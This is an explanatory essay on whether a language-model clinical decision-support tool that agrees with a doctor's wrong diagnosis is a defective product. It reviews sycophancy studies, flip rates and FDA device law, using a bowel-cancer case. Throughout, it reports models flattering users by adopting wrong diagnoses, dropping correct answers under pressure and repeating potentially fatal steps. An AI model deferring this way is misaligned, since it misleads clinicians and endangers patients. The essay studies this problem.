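# Whether a clinical decision-support tool that agrees with its user's mistakes can be a defective product

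## What it means for a clinical tool to agree with a mistake

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Some of it now runs on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose. A doctor can ask such a tool whether a working diagnosis is right, and sometimes the tool agrees with a wrong one. If the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the software was a defective product, whether the doctor was negligent, or both.

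Suppose a family doctor sees a 58-year-old patient with rectal bleeding and iron-deficiency anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells that often comes from slow blood loss. The doctor types the findings into a clinical decision-support tool and adds, "I think this is haemorrhoids, do you agree?" The tool agrees, although haemorrhoids that explain the bleeding would only rarely explain the anaemia, and a bleeding tumour would explain both. The doctor treats the haemorrhoids and orders nothing further. Fourteen months later the patient turns out to have colorectal cancer. When someone enters the same findings without the doctor's opinion, the tool recommends a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera.

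A neutral query, like the one at the end of the case, gives the tool the same facts but leaves out the user's opinion. If the tool had also failed to recommend a colonoscopy on the neutral query, it would just be bad at spotting bowel cancer. But it did recommend one on that query, and a single sentence giving the doctor's opinion led it to a worse answer. This is deference, a tool's shift towards the view its user has stated without new evidence for that view. The research literature calls it sycophancy.

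### From alerts to assistants

Computer-based clinical decision support dates from the 1970s. According to the 2020 review *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, the early systems were time-consuming, fitted poorly with other systems and were often confined to universities. People were already asking who would be at fault when a doctor followed a system that could not fully explain itself.

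The classic clinical decision-support tool matches a patient's characteristics against a store of medical rules. One example in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* reported in 2023 that clinicians override or ignore about 90% of such alerts, usually for good reasons such as irrelevance or bad timing. Rule-based alerts still made up most clinical decision support in early 2025, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*.

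An alert of this kind has many faults, but the doctor's opinion cannot stop it from firing. A rule set to fire on "iron-deficiency anaemia, over 50, no colonoscopy on record" fires for every patient who meets those criteria, and the doctor can dismiss it only afterwards.

Language-model tools take in free text. *A roadmap for medical large language models*, a 2026 review, describes a conversational use in which the model summarises a case, points out missing or conflicting information and proposes explanations. This is an improvement on alerts, but it also allows the doctor's opinion to become part of the input. A language model builds its answer by predicting the next piece of text from all the text before it. That text can include both "Haemoglobin low" and "I think this is haemorrhoids", and no fixed rule makes the model treat the first as a finding and the second as a guess.

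### Four answers that look alike

Agreeing with the user is not in itself a fault. Suppose a 25-year-old has bright red blood on the toilet paper, haemorrhoids that the doctor has seen on examination, and a normal blood count. The doctor types the same sentence and the tool agrees. The agreement is correct, and a tool that disagreed would lead to procedures people do not need. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, makes this distinction in its measure. It first grades the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then counts agreement as a failure only where the claim called for correction.

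The 58-year-old's case is one of deference provided that the doctor's message contained no new evidence, and this condition is what the parties will dispute. If the doctor had added that a colonoscopy three months earlier was clear, a move from "colonoscopy" to "probably haemorrhoids" would have been sensible. A defender of the tool can also argue that the doctor's opinion is itself a kind of evidence, because the doctor has examined the patient and the tool has not. This argument has some merit, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study that much of the later work builds on, calls how far a model should move towards its user a "nuanced question". But the doctor in the invented case reported no finding beyond those in the neutral query, and the opinion did not account for the anaemia.

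A tool can also stay silent about a mistake without endorsing it. Suppose a doctor asks only for the dose of a haemorrhoid cream, and the blood results in the same note show anaemia. The tool gives the dose and doesn't mention the anaemia. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make omission a separate step on their seven-step scale of replies, between a neutral answer and implicit validation. Most tests would miss it. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) measured deference with multiple-choice medical questions, and acknowledges that this format does not fully capture replies that leave out contradictory evidence. Silence may also have nothing to do with deference, since a tool can answer only the dosing question whatever the doctor believes.

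Finally, the tool may accept a wrong fact. The doctor looks at last year's blood test and types that the haemoglobin is normal. The tool agrees with the diagnosis of haemorrhoids, which is reasonable given the facts it has. Sharma and colleagues tested something close to this with 15 famous poems. They first checked that each AI assistant could name the true poet, then wrote 300 prompts that credited the poems to somebody else and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently accepted the false credit, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's work. The assistants could supply the right name, whereas a tool with no access to the laboratory record cannot detect the doctor's mistake, and this difference could matter in court. The manufacturer could not rely on it if the tool were connected to the record.

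The neutral query separates deference from plain error, but studies differ in how strictly they apply it. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) defines medical sycophancy as a shift towards the user's false claim at the expense of the verified answer, yet its single-message trials count any wrong answer that matches the claim, including answers the model might have got wrong without it. Its two-message trials keep only the cases in which the model first answered correctly. Christophe and colleagues also count only questions that a model got right without the user's suggestion, and they subtract an estimate of random switching because some models change their answers under almost any change of wording. A lawyer who reruns the 58-year-old's case once has weaker evidence than this, and would need to run each version several times at minimum.

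### Where deference comes from

The usual explanation for this agreement is training on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text and asks people to rank its answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. A rater who does not know the correct answer may well prefer a reply that confirms the user's view to one that contradicts it.

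Sharma and colleagues had a language model label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

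A small bias can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. In an idealised version of the training, each possible answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Take invented numbers: before training, a model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher. With β at 1, agreement rises to about 40%. With the scores reversed it would fall, to about 8%. And if the model never agreed with the claim to begin with, there is nothing to multiply.

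Shapira and colleagues wrote general-knowledge prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with real reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. For the rest, training on human approval would favour correcting the mistake.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had probably contributed. It also admitted that it had no pre-release test for the behaviour and that the users who tried the update early had seemed to like it.

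Research from late 2026 suggests that approval training amplifies a model's tendency to agree with users more than it creates it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three sets of human preference data and found only a weak pull towards agreement, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured deference in three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised deference in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the deference was already present by the end of an earlier stage, in which a model imitates example answers. They caution that larger commercial models, themselves products of approval training, wrote many of those answers, so approval training may have influenced the small models indirectly.

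The study closest to the invented case is *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026). They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how much it shifted the model's probabilities. Models trained only on text, with no approval training, shifted towards the claim, and did so more when it came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, even though it doesn't imply that B is correct. Later training increased the effect of the user's opinion in three of the five model families. It also added a separate habit of abandoning a correct answer when the user objects in a second message.

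The family doctor gave an opinion in the first message, so the older tendency is the relevant one, if these results from small models and one-letter answers carry over to a clinical product. The exact training stage may matter less to a court than to researchers, because some developer chose the text, the example answers and the raters. That developer may not be the company that sold the tool, since a vendor that builds on another firm's model may control little beyond the instructions and the interface.

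### The doctor's half of the error

Automation bias is the human tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Deference is the reverse, in which the tool goes along with the user's mistake. The FDA also uses the idea of automation bias in its guidance on which software counts as a device.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the product was fake and the experimenters set its error rate,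 these figures show how strongly wrong suggestions can influence readers but are weak evidence of how often they cause harm in a clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that showing the software's reasons does not consistently reduce this bias and occasionally increases trust in wrong advice.

In the invented case, the two tendencies reinforce each other. The doctor's guess shapes the tool's answer, the answer looks like a second opinion, and the doctor stops looking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the doctor is 70% sure of haemorrhoids and the tool agrees with correct diagnoses 95% of the time. If it agreed with wrong ones only 5% of the time, its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence to about 98%. If deference makes it agree with wrong ones 30% of the time, its agreement should raise that confidence only to about 88%.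 A doctor who takes the tool for an independent colleague therefore puts the chance of error at about 2% when it is really about 12%. Real models vary widely in how often they defer to the user.

No experiment cited here tested the whole loop, in which a clinician's view influences the tool and the tool's answer then influences the clinician. Dratsch's radiologists saw ratings that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the radiologists' views could not influence the ratings. The tests of deference involve no clinician who acts on the answer. We can therefore only infer, though fairly safely, that the two effects together are worse than either alone. A tool's score on its own is also a poor guide to how doctors perform with it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly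 improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

### Three bodies of law

Device regulation governs what a maker may sell, and on what conditions, before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the FDA enforces it, and it covers only software that meets the statutory definition of a medical device. According to the FDA, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that definition. To be excluded, the software must meet four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Excluded software can be sold without FDA clearance or approval.

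Product liability law determines whether the maker or seller of a defective product must compensate a person injured by the defect. In the United States, it is mostly state law. Courts distinguish manufacturing defects in individual units, design defects shared by every unit, and inadequate warnings. A tool's tendency to agree with its user's mistakes would normally be a design issue, because every copy shares it. For design defects, many courts require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version. The claimant may first have to establish that software is a product.

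Malpractice is a clinician's liability for negligence. The patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances, and that this caused the harm. A tool cannot commit malpractice, but the clinician's decision to consult it, whether sensible or not, is one of those circumstances.

The three apply different tests to different parties, so a tool can pass one and fail another. The hypothetical tool reads typed text instead of scans, addresses a professional, and deals with a decision that can wait a few days, so it may well reach the market lawfully without FDA review. A jury could still find its design defective if the claimant's expert showed that a version that first answered the neutral query was feasible and would have recommended the colonoscopy. Conversely, a company that sells a device without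 the required clearance breaks federal law even if the software never harms anyone, but without an injury there is no product claim. The three are not entirely separate, because federal approval of the highest-risk devices can block many claims under state law.

The doctor's position is separate, but it depends on the same facts. The more obvious it is that bleeding and anaemia at 58 called for a colonoscopy, the worse the tool's agreement looks, and the harder it is for the doctor to justify relying on it.

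## How often medical language models give way to a wrong opinion

A single wrong answer about the 58-year-old's bleeding could be due to chance. To test whether a model generally defers to users, researchers give it many cases, each with and without a wrong opinion from the user, and compare the answers. The flip rate is the share of correct answers to neutral queries that become wrong when the user states a wrong opinion.

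In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described working out their own diagnosis first and then asking a language model to verify or challenge it. Using a model this way exposes doctors to the risk that it will agree with a wrong diagnosis.

### What the flip rate counts

Suppose a researcher puts 100 cases to a tool twice, first neutrally and then with a doctor's wrong diagnosis added. The numbers are invented.

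| | Right with the wrong opinion | Wrong with the wrong opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the neutral query | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong on the neutral query | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The tool answered 80 of the 100 cases correctly on the neutral query, but got 20 of those 80 wrong when the doctor gave an opinion, a flip rate of 25%. Its accuracy fell by only 18 percentage points because two wrong answers happened to become right. The tool was wrong both times in the other 18 cases, which is ordinary inaccuracy. The 58-year-old's case belongs with the 20 in which the tool changed a right answer to a wrong one.

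Some of those 20 flips may be random. If repeating the neutral query would have turned four of the 80 right answers wrong, the doctor's opinion accounts for only about 16 of the flips.

The flip rate measures deference only if the doctor adds an opinion and no new findings. A tool that ignored everything its user said, including real findings, would have a flip rate of zero, so it also helps to know how often the tool corrects its own wrong answer when the doctor is right.

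### When a clinician or specialist is wrong

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, measured something very close to this flip rate. In March 2026 they gave five models 200 cases in Turkish, half of them with images, and asked for the single most likely diagnosis. They then repeated each case with an added sentence saying the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In a third version, the sentence said an oral and maxillofacial radiologist had stated that the finding was consistent with that diagnosis.

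| Model | Correct on neutral query | Flip rate, "is thought to be" | Flip rate, radiologist's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 25.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 19.4% | 51.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 14.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 27.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 12.3% | 28.3% |

Gemini was the most accurate model on the neutral query, but it changed about half of its correct answers to the wrong diagnosis suggested by the supposed radiologist. These rates are biased downward because they exclude changes to a third diagnosis, and upward because each prompt was run only once, so some of the changes counted are random.

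One could also object that a sensible colleague would give weight to the radiologist's view, because the specialist might have seen something the model had not. The family doctor's "I think this is haemorrhoids" probably falls between the two wordings, because it comes from a professional who is not a specialist in the field.

Geduk and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence fell from 90 in the neutral version to 77 in the radiologist version, while accuracy fell further, from 59% to 36%. With the radiologist's view in the prompt, the models were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a doctor could not have used the stated confidence to spot a flip.

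The trade publication RYOrtho reports that models in an orthopaedic study answered 78% of its benchmark questions correctly without a hint and 48% correctly when given an incorrect hint.

Christophe and colleagues tested how a user's claim to be an expert affects a model's response to wrong suggestions. They took four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and added either "I think the correct answer is x" or the same sentence after "I am a medical expert", with each wrong option in turn as x. Their score is roughly the share of wrong suggestions that a model adopts on questions it had answered correctly, minus an allowance for random switching. The smallest Llama model adopted 17% of the "expert's" wrong suggestions, but it also switched to other wrong options so often that its adjusted score was zero.

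With the plain opinion, six leading models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. With the title added, Mistral Large 3 rose to 0.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.27, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.05. The paper gives conflicting figures for GPT-5.2, with 0.17 in the table and "at or below 0.05" in the text. The higher figure is more plausible because the same table shows the model's accuracy dropping by 11 points.

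Christophe and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at resisting a user's wrong opinion. This holds in the Qwen 3 family when the user states the opinion without claiming expertise. Models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.24 to 0.30, and those with 14 billion or more scored about 0.10. But when the user claimed to be an expert, the largest model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.38, above the smallest model's 0.27. The expert figures are more relevant to a clinical product because its users are professionals.

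The paper also reports that "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, performed very poorly when given the expert's claim and often built an argument for the user's wrong option. This finding calls for caution because the paper's detailed table gives identical scores for the plain and expert wordings in these models.

Christophe and colleagues moved the title from the user's message to the model's standing instructions ("You are an assistant to a medical expert"), which the vendor of a clinical tool writes. The score then fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.31 to 0.13 for Mistral Large 3.

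*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the family doctor's consultation. The researchers ran 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through eight models in 21 configurations, 20 times per condition. Each model received the case either alone or with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, plus an instruction to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The family doctor's message similarly named haemorrhoids and left out cancer.

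The misleading list made the models less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their own lists, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell. The test was lenient, because a model could list up to seven diagnoses and the correct one counted in any position. These figures are also net changes in accuracy, so the share of cases in which a model dropped a correct diagnosis may be higher.

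Clinicians then graded 246 of the bad next steps by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Averaged over all configurations, 32.1% of these steps appeared at least once, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half of the runs. A doctor normally sees one answer, so the risk in a single consultation is lower than the "at least once" figures.

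Lopez and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from sycophancy. A doctor can see that a tool is agreeing when it replies "yes, I agree", but when the doctor's guess appears in a list presented as the tool's own analysis, it looks like independent confirmation. Both are forms of deference, but the second seems harder for a doctor to guard against.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 American physicians who worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, giving their assessment either before or after they saw the model's. In the 58 cases the researchers later checked, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the model went first.

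This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the full loop from doctor to tool and back to doctor, but its overlap figures count right and wrong diagnoses together. The physicians scored better with the tool in either order, at 82% and 85% against 75% with conventional resources, so a tool can echo its users and still help them on average.

### Good corrections and bad ones

In a further experiment by Lopez and colleagues, a simulated clinician disputed each model's final diagnosis, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. GPT-4o accepted 100% of the correct diagnoses and 97% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning accepted only 6 to 7% of the wrong diagnoses, but also only 26 to 28% of the correct ones.

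A developer could therefore cut the flip rate by making a tool less likely to change its answers, including wrong ones, and some patients would be worse off. The arguments in this experiment used facts already in the case, so the experiment does not show how the models would respond to a new finding such as a scan result.

When clinicians gave reasons for a wrong answer, the effect was opposite on different models. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 74% when the clinician gave none. The family doctor gave no reasons, so whether the tool gave way could depend heavily on which model the vendor had chosen.

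*Why LLMs Give In* tested five openly available models on 500 consumer-health questions in 1.2 million trials, varying the user's role, the evidence offered, the timing of the false claim and whether the model had been given the verified answer. The models gave way in 2.5% of trials when the false claim came with the question, and in 7.0% when the user challenged a correct answer. When the user claimed to be a physician, the odds of a model giving way were 1.8 times those for a layperson if the false claim came in the first message, and 2.6 times if it came in a later challenge.

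Invented citations made the models more likely to defer when they appeared in the first message, but less likely when they appeared in a later challenge. The researchers suggest that a model which has already answered can use more of its reasoning to check the source. Models with the verified answer in their instructions gave way less often, but still did so in 6.3% of challenges.

These rates are far below those for dental radiology, probably because most of the questions had settled factual answers, while the radiology cases had plausible rival diagnoses. Within the study, deference also varied more by type of question than by model. It averaged 16.6% on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, and between 1.8% and 5.5% in the other categories. A low average can therefore hide a high rate for one type of question, and a test with no bowel-cancer cases would be poor evidence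 about the 58-year-old's case.

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged the models' diagnoses over four rounds, moving from mild confusion to open scepticism. Across 897 diagnostic cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 94% of its original diagnoses to the end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 16% and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 5%. The study counted every change of answer as sycophancy, even from wrong to right, so these figures do not measure how often the models gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

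On 1,000 research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Most of the other models also abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. The family doctor's tool agreed at once, without being pushed.

### When a patient is wrong

Tests with simulated patients are weaker evidence of how models respond to clinicians. A patient's claim carries less professional authority than a clinician's, and some of these tests measure whether a model grants a request, not whether it changes its assessment. However, tests with simulated patients cover more models and show how much the results depend on the test's design.

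An early study, *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), tested five leading models with requests that wrongly treated equivalent drugs as different. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even when they knew enough to see that the requests made no sense.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency-department conversations with 19 models in the role of doctor. Another model played a patient who spent ten exchanges pressing for something that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a low-risk headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for acute back pain. The share of conversations in which the doctor gave in ranged from 0% for two models to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. It varied little among the patient's five tactics, averaging between 35% and 39% for each.

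The kind of request mattered more. GPT-5 never agreed to the opioids or the antibiotics, but it ordered the CT scan in 52% of the conversations in which it was requested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that never gave in during Peng and colleagues' test, although it abandoned 84% of its diagnoses when Kim and colleagues pressured it. The tasks were different, and Peng and colleagues had put the relevant guideline in the model's instructions. It would therefore be a mistake to treat an underlying model's published rate as the rate for a product built on it.

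*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models resist a user's belief more when it is further from the truth. Nine models received 1,391 cases, and a simulated patient repeated a belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. When the belief was a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, the models adopted it 32% of the time on average. The rate was 11% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna, both newer than the models in most of the other studies. Some models accepted an invented disease. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of the conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

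Counting only the cases where a model adopts the patient's belief understates the damage. When the patient suggested a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, mostly to one the patient had not suggested. Both of these newer models lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam-style cases. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a diagnosis, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations across all nine models. This looks more like a general tendency to change the diagnosis when challenged than a response to what the patient believes.

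*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect from emotion. The study used the records of 67 real patients with unruptured brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) to compare three models' advice with the decisions of a hospital's specialist team. It presented each case as a clinical summary, as a neutral first-person account, and as accounts from patients who feared either treatment or going without it.

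Between 78% and 97% of the definite recommendations stayed the same when the framing changed. When the patient expressed anxiety, 18 recommendations moved away from the specialists' decision and ten moved towards it. These numbers are small, and expressing anxiety is not the same as stating a wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT also recommended treatment more often than the specialists under every framing, which is inaccuracy rather than deference.

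### What reduced it

Several changes that need no retraining helped. Lopez and colleagues placed a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's reasoning. With GPT-5, this restored the 10.4 points of accuracy lost to the misleading list, and the model still benefited when the clinician's list was good. A vendor could add such a statement automatically. The method was less reliable for the most dangerous advice, and GPT-5 continued to repeat many of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run.

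They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

Training can also help. Chen and colleagues got models to reject nearly all of the illogical drug requests by combining better prompts with further training. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma, changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations about a close alternative, compared with 79% for the original Gemma.

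The most obvious remedy for the family doctor's case is to have the tool answer a neutral query before the doctor enters an opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily, and Geduk and colleagues also propose it but say they did not test it. The 3% overlap in Everett and colleagues' trial suggests that this order keeps the tool's first answer independent. That independence may not last, because the doctor can still argue with the answer afterwards.

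### Products and patients

Nearly all of these experiments tested general-purpose models with scripted or simulated users, and many used exam questions or published cases. A product may add a medical database, its own instructions and a filter on the answers, any of which could raise or lower the flip rate.

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice that OpenEvidence, a deployed decision-support platform for physicians, gives on how urgently patients need care. The paper contrasts it with ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that, in an earlier benchmark, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies and was susceptible to social anchoring, the pull of other people's opinions. The finding that OpenEvidence errs toward caution on urgency is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the platform would hold on to a correct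 diagnosis when a doctor disagrees.

Tools connected to patient records raise a further problem, because a record usually contains the doctor's working diagnosis. If the family doctor had already written "haemorrhoids" in the notes, a connected tool would have received that opinion whatever question the doctor typed. A pilot study in Northern California, *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, had AI agents judge whether doctors had been right to order blood cultures. Even with neutral prompts, the agents tended to agree with the care team, though this does not prove deference, since the team may often have been right.

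Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the AI models clinicians use lack independent evaluations and real-world data on whether they improve patients' outcomes. None of the studies counts patients injured because a tool deferred to a clinician. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the death of Joe Riley, who had leukaemia and refused his oncologist's treatment after an AI system supported his false belief that he had a rare complication. The user in that case was the patient rather than a clinician, and one case cannot show how often such harm occurs.

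## What American device law assumes about the clinician's review

The vendor of the family doctor's tool did not have to show the FDA a flip rate, or any other test result, if the tool counts as non-device CDS, meaning software that the 21st Century Cures Act keeps outside the definition of a medical device. GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, carries the exclusion as section 360j(o)(1)(E) of title 21 of the US Code. Its four conditions are:

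1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or from monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
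4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion is independent review. All four depend on what the maker intends the software to do, which can differ from what the software does.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance that does not bind the courts. It replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The current version, dated 29 January, makes a minor correction by deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

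### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

Software companies disliked the 2022 guidance. According to the National Law Review, an industry group called the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw it, and the FDA refused in January 2025. But a year later the agency loosened the guidance without seeking public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a post on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger call the lack of public comment unusual.

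| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition | Some risk scores appear among the examples that the FDA will leave alone |
| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Discussed mainly under the fourth, though the examples still fail both |
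| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the third condition | Discussed under the fourth |

Lawyers disagree about what the first change means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets it to mean that software giving a single recommendation can be non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger think such software is still a device and the FDA has only chosen not to regulate it. The guidance supports them because it uses the term "enforcement discretion", and the FDA would have no device rules to enforce if the software were not a device. The vendor can sell the software either way, but the FDA could withdraw its discretion without an act of Congress.

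In its 2022 passage on automation bias, the FDA gave two reasons why clinicians might rely too much on software. One was urgency. The other was that a user who sees a single answer, rather than a list of options, is more likely to accept it without considering other information. When the FDA moved the passage in 2026, it kept urgency but dropped the point about single answers. The deleted reason is the one that fits the family doctor, who had days to think and received one answer.

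Cooley criticises what remains because the FDA's only cited support for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. The complaint about the citation is fair, but better evidence for the bias exists. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, and reading mammograms is not emergency work. Neither version of the guidance addresses the clinician's influence on the software.

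### The family doctor's tool under the four conditions

The tool easily meets the first condition because the doctor typed an age, a symptom and a blood result, and the FDA treats a single laboratory value as medical information, not a signal. A tool that examined images of the bowel would not meet it. If the vendor added image analysis to the same product, the statute would still keep the text function outside device law, although the FDA could assess the text function's effect on the image function.

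The second condition covers the kind of information the software may use, and the doctor's opinion seems to qualify. The FDA describes medical information about a patient as the type that professionals may generally exchange in a clinical conversation. Its examples include a heart tracing on which a professional has noted an abnormal rhythm. Doctors ordinarily tell each other things like "I think this is haemorrhoids". The condition does not require software to separate such opinions from findings.

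The third condition requires that the user be a health professional, such as a family doctor, and that the output be a recommendation rather than a specific diagnosis or directive. The same software would be a device if the vendor sold it for patients to use. Under the 2022 guidance, even a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease failed the second requirement, so a tool built to answer "Yes, this looks like haemorrhoids" would probably have failed too.

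One of the 2026 examples, which is close to the running case, describes software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and that may give just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Cancer is not highly improbable in a 58-year-old with bleeding and iron-deficiency anaemia, so the tool's answer falls outside the example. The vendor would reply that the FDA judges software by its intended function, and that its tool is meant to name alternatives whenever they are plausible, as its answer to the neutral query proves. The tool stopped naming them because the doctor stated an opinion.

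It is also unclear who decides that the alternatives are improbable enough. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary, advises developers to evaluate when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate and notes that the scope of the exception remains open. A developer who used only neutral queries for that evaluation would miss the cases in which the tool left out alternatives because of the user's opinion.

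Urgent uses fail the fourth condition because the clinician has no time to review anything. For other uses, the FDA recommends that the vendor disclose the intended use, the inputs, how it developed and tested the algorithm, and what is known and unknown about the individual patient. In the 2026 version of its guidance, the FDA asks for less technical detail than it did in the 2022 version and accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level suited to the user.

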